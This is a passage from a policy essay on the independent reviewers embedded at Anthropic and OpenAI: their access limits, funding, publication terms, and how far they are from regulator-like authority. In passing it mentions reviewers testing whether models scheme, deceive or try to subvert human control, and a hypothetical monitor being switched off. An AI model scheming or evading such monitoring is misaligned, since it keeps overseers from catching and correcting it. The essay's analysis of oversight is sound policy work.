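Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also sells AI services to other businesses, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

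OpenAI signed with four organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules on access, conflicts of interest and publication. The rules let the company redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Each reviewer then negotiated its own scope.

| Reviewer at OpenAI | Team and term | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
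| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | First of two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI's common rules |
| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Nothing on internal-only models; redactions of non-public information |
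| Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training | Publishes some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Of the four, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gave the fullest account of its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on each request for more access. Transluce warns that its access is not "employee-like", and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

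Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only for released models. The board committee could therefore learn about a danger in OpenAI's next product while the public and the government read only about its current products.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives the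 company a say over the evidence that outsiders are least able to get.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, which were voluntary, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor that mostly advises OpenAI's researchers is not much of an outside check.

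Apollo itself has since criticized the limits on its access as too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on December 4. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said the assignment covered "one part of one model's training". Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, that such work might achieve little if reviewers lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. It proposed that reviewers test specific safety claims by the developer, as it does in the OpenAI pilot. One of the pilot's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this, but Apollo could support it only after searching most of the records of internal use.

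### What METR has found

Before METR had staff inside Anthropic, it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research, and cited a survey of Anthropic's staff as part of the evidence. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

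METR wrote that, given only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR published its original review alongside one that accounted for the expected changes, so readers could see both the mistakes and the corrections.

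The August risk report raised a more serious question, because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up progress. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The difference between that figure and the public statement that the factor was "not yet" two matters less than Brinsa suggests by making it his main story, because the indicator was uncertain by far more than 0.03. A better criticism is that the public version made the speedup sound further below two than the private version did.

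On November 5, METR published its judgment that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed of current models.

METR's review probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it was below the threshold, but the company had also begun selling shares to the public, and its lawyers had good reason to disclose the risk. On December 4, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so it is hard to credit METR with that decision either.

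### Who can dismiss the reviewers

Amodei compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison describes their daily work well, since both reviewers and examiners have desks in the building, read internal records and talk to employees. Their legal positions are very different, as was that of the JASON scientists in 1995.

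| | JASON, 1995 | METR at Anthropic | Reviewers at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | JASON chose its members; the Energy Department chose JASON | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the organizations; it also approves Transluce's staff | A federal agency |
| Who can end their access | The Energy Department | Anthropic | OpenAI | The agency |
| Who receives the full findings | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI; its board's safety committee gets Transluce's | The agency and the bank |
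| Who can act on a bad finding | The president | Anthropic | OpenAI | The agency |

Congress has given examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, the power to inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bureau can fine a bank, remove its executives, or order it to stop an unsafe practice. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. Banks fund this supervision through fees, but they cannot dismiss their examiners.

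The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

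The point about authority is correct. The point about social ties is weaker, because almost any group able to judge this work would have them. Several of JASON's weapon designers had worked for the laboratories whose claims they were checking, and they still found that the country did not need the small tests. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in May and November count in METR's favor. But JASON's sponsor, the government, could gain from an unwelcome answer because it wanted to know whether a ban was safe. Anthropic can also gain from criticism, since it does not want to release a dangerous model, but it has many competing reasons to proceed.

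Bank examination also has weaknesses that METR's work does not share. Examination reports are confidential, so depositors learn much less from a bank examiner than the public has learned from METR. Supervisors also do not always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that officials had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems.

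Nuclear power plants are a closer precedent than banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, has kept resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require the owner to give them free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is almost exactly what Amodei and Altman promised. The Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant so that inspectors don't grow too close to the staff. It also publishes the inspectors' reports and can order a reactor to shut down.

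### What contracts and laws would have to change

A contract could fix some of this without an act of Congress. The most useful change would be to send the unredacted report to the government as well as the company. Transluce's agreement already sends one to a board committee, so adding the government would take a few lines. Some companies may doubt that criminal penalties for officials who leak trade secrets protect them enough. Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee METR's full report, which suggests that companies will not do this voluntarily.

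Contracts could also set a minimum term and let a company remove reviewers only for a stated cause, such as a breach of security. A company that ended the arrangement early would have to give its reasons publicly. Reviewers could choose which teams and training runs to examine. Redactions could expire after two years unless the company justified them again. To keep the most open company from being at a disadvantage, the White House could ask every company that signed its safety accord to accept these terms, though any company could still refuse.

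Funding the reviewers is the easier problem. Thirty reviewers, six at each of five companies, would cost about $8 million a year at the ordinary federal pay ceiling. That is most of CAISSI's present budget but a small part of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in the Accenture partnership. The companies could pay equal fees into a common fund, and an independent board could hire and assign the reviewers, so that no reviewer's income would depend on pleasing one company.

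Congress would have to pass a law to create reviewers whom AI companies could not refuse. The law could require the largest developers to admit accredited reviewers, give them access to unreleased models and training records, and protect employees who talk to them. It would also need to require reviewers to report serious dangers to the government immediately. California's 2025 law on frontier AI took a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company's own summary is much weaker than an outsider's report, but the law shows that a legislature can create a channel for reporting such risks to the government.

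The law would also have to name an official who could act on a report, for example by delaying a release or a training run. Anthropic may support something like this. White told the Commons committee that Amodei had proposed principles for legislation that included a speed limit on AI improving itself. Only someone with access to unreleased models could enforce such a limit.

Companies can reasonably object to giving reviewers such duties, because employees may speak more freely to METR than to someone who could start an investigation. Since 1976, American aviation has handled this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to the agency that licenses them. An AI law could likewise keep employees' names confidential when they talk to reviewers, while still requiring the reviewers to report any dangers they find.

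The law would need to restrict the government too. Officials could use a reviewer's report to help a favored competitor, or to punish a company in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic would have had little reason to admit a government reviewer in the last week of February 2026, while Hegseth was threatening to compel it to supply an unrestricted Claude. Congress could keep reviewers' findings out of contract disputes and let a company ask a judge to enforce that rule.
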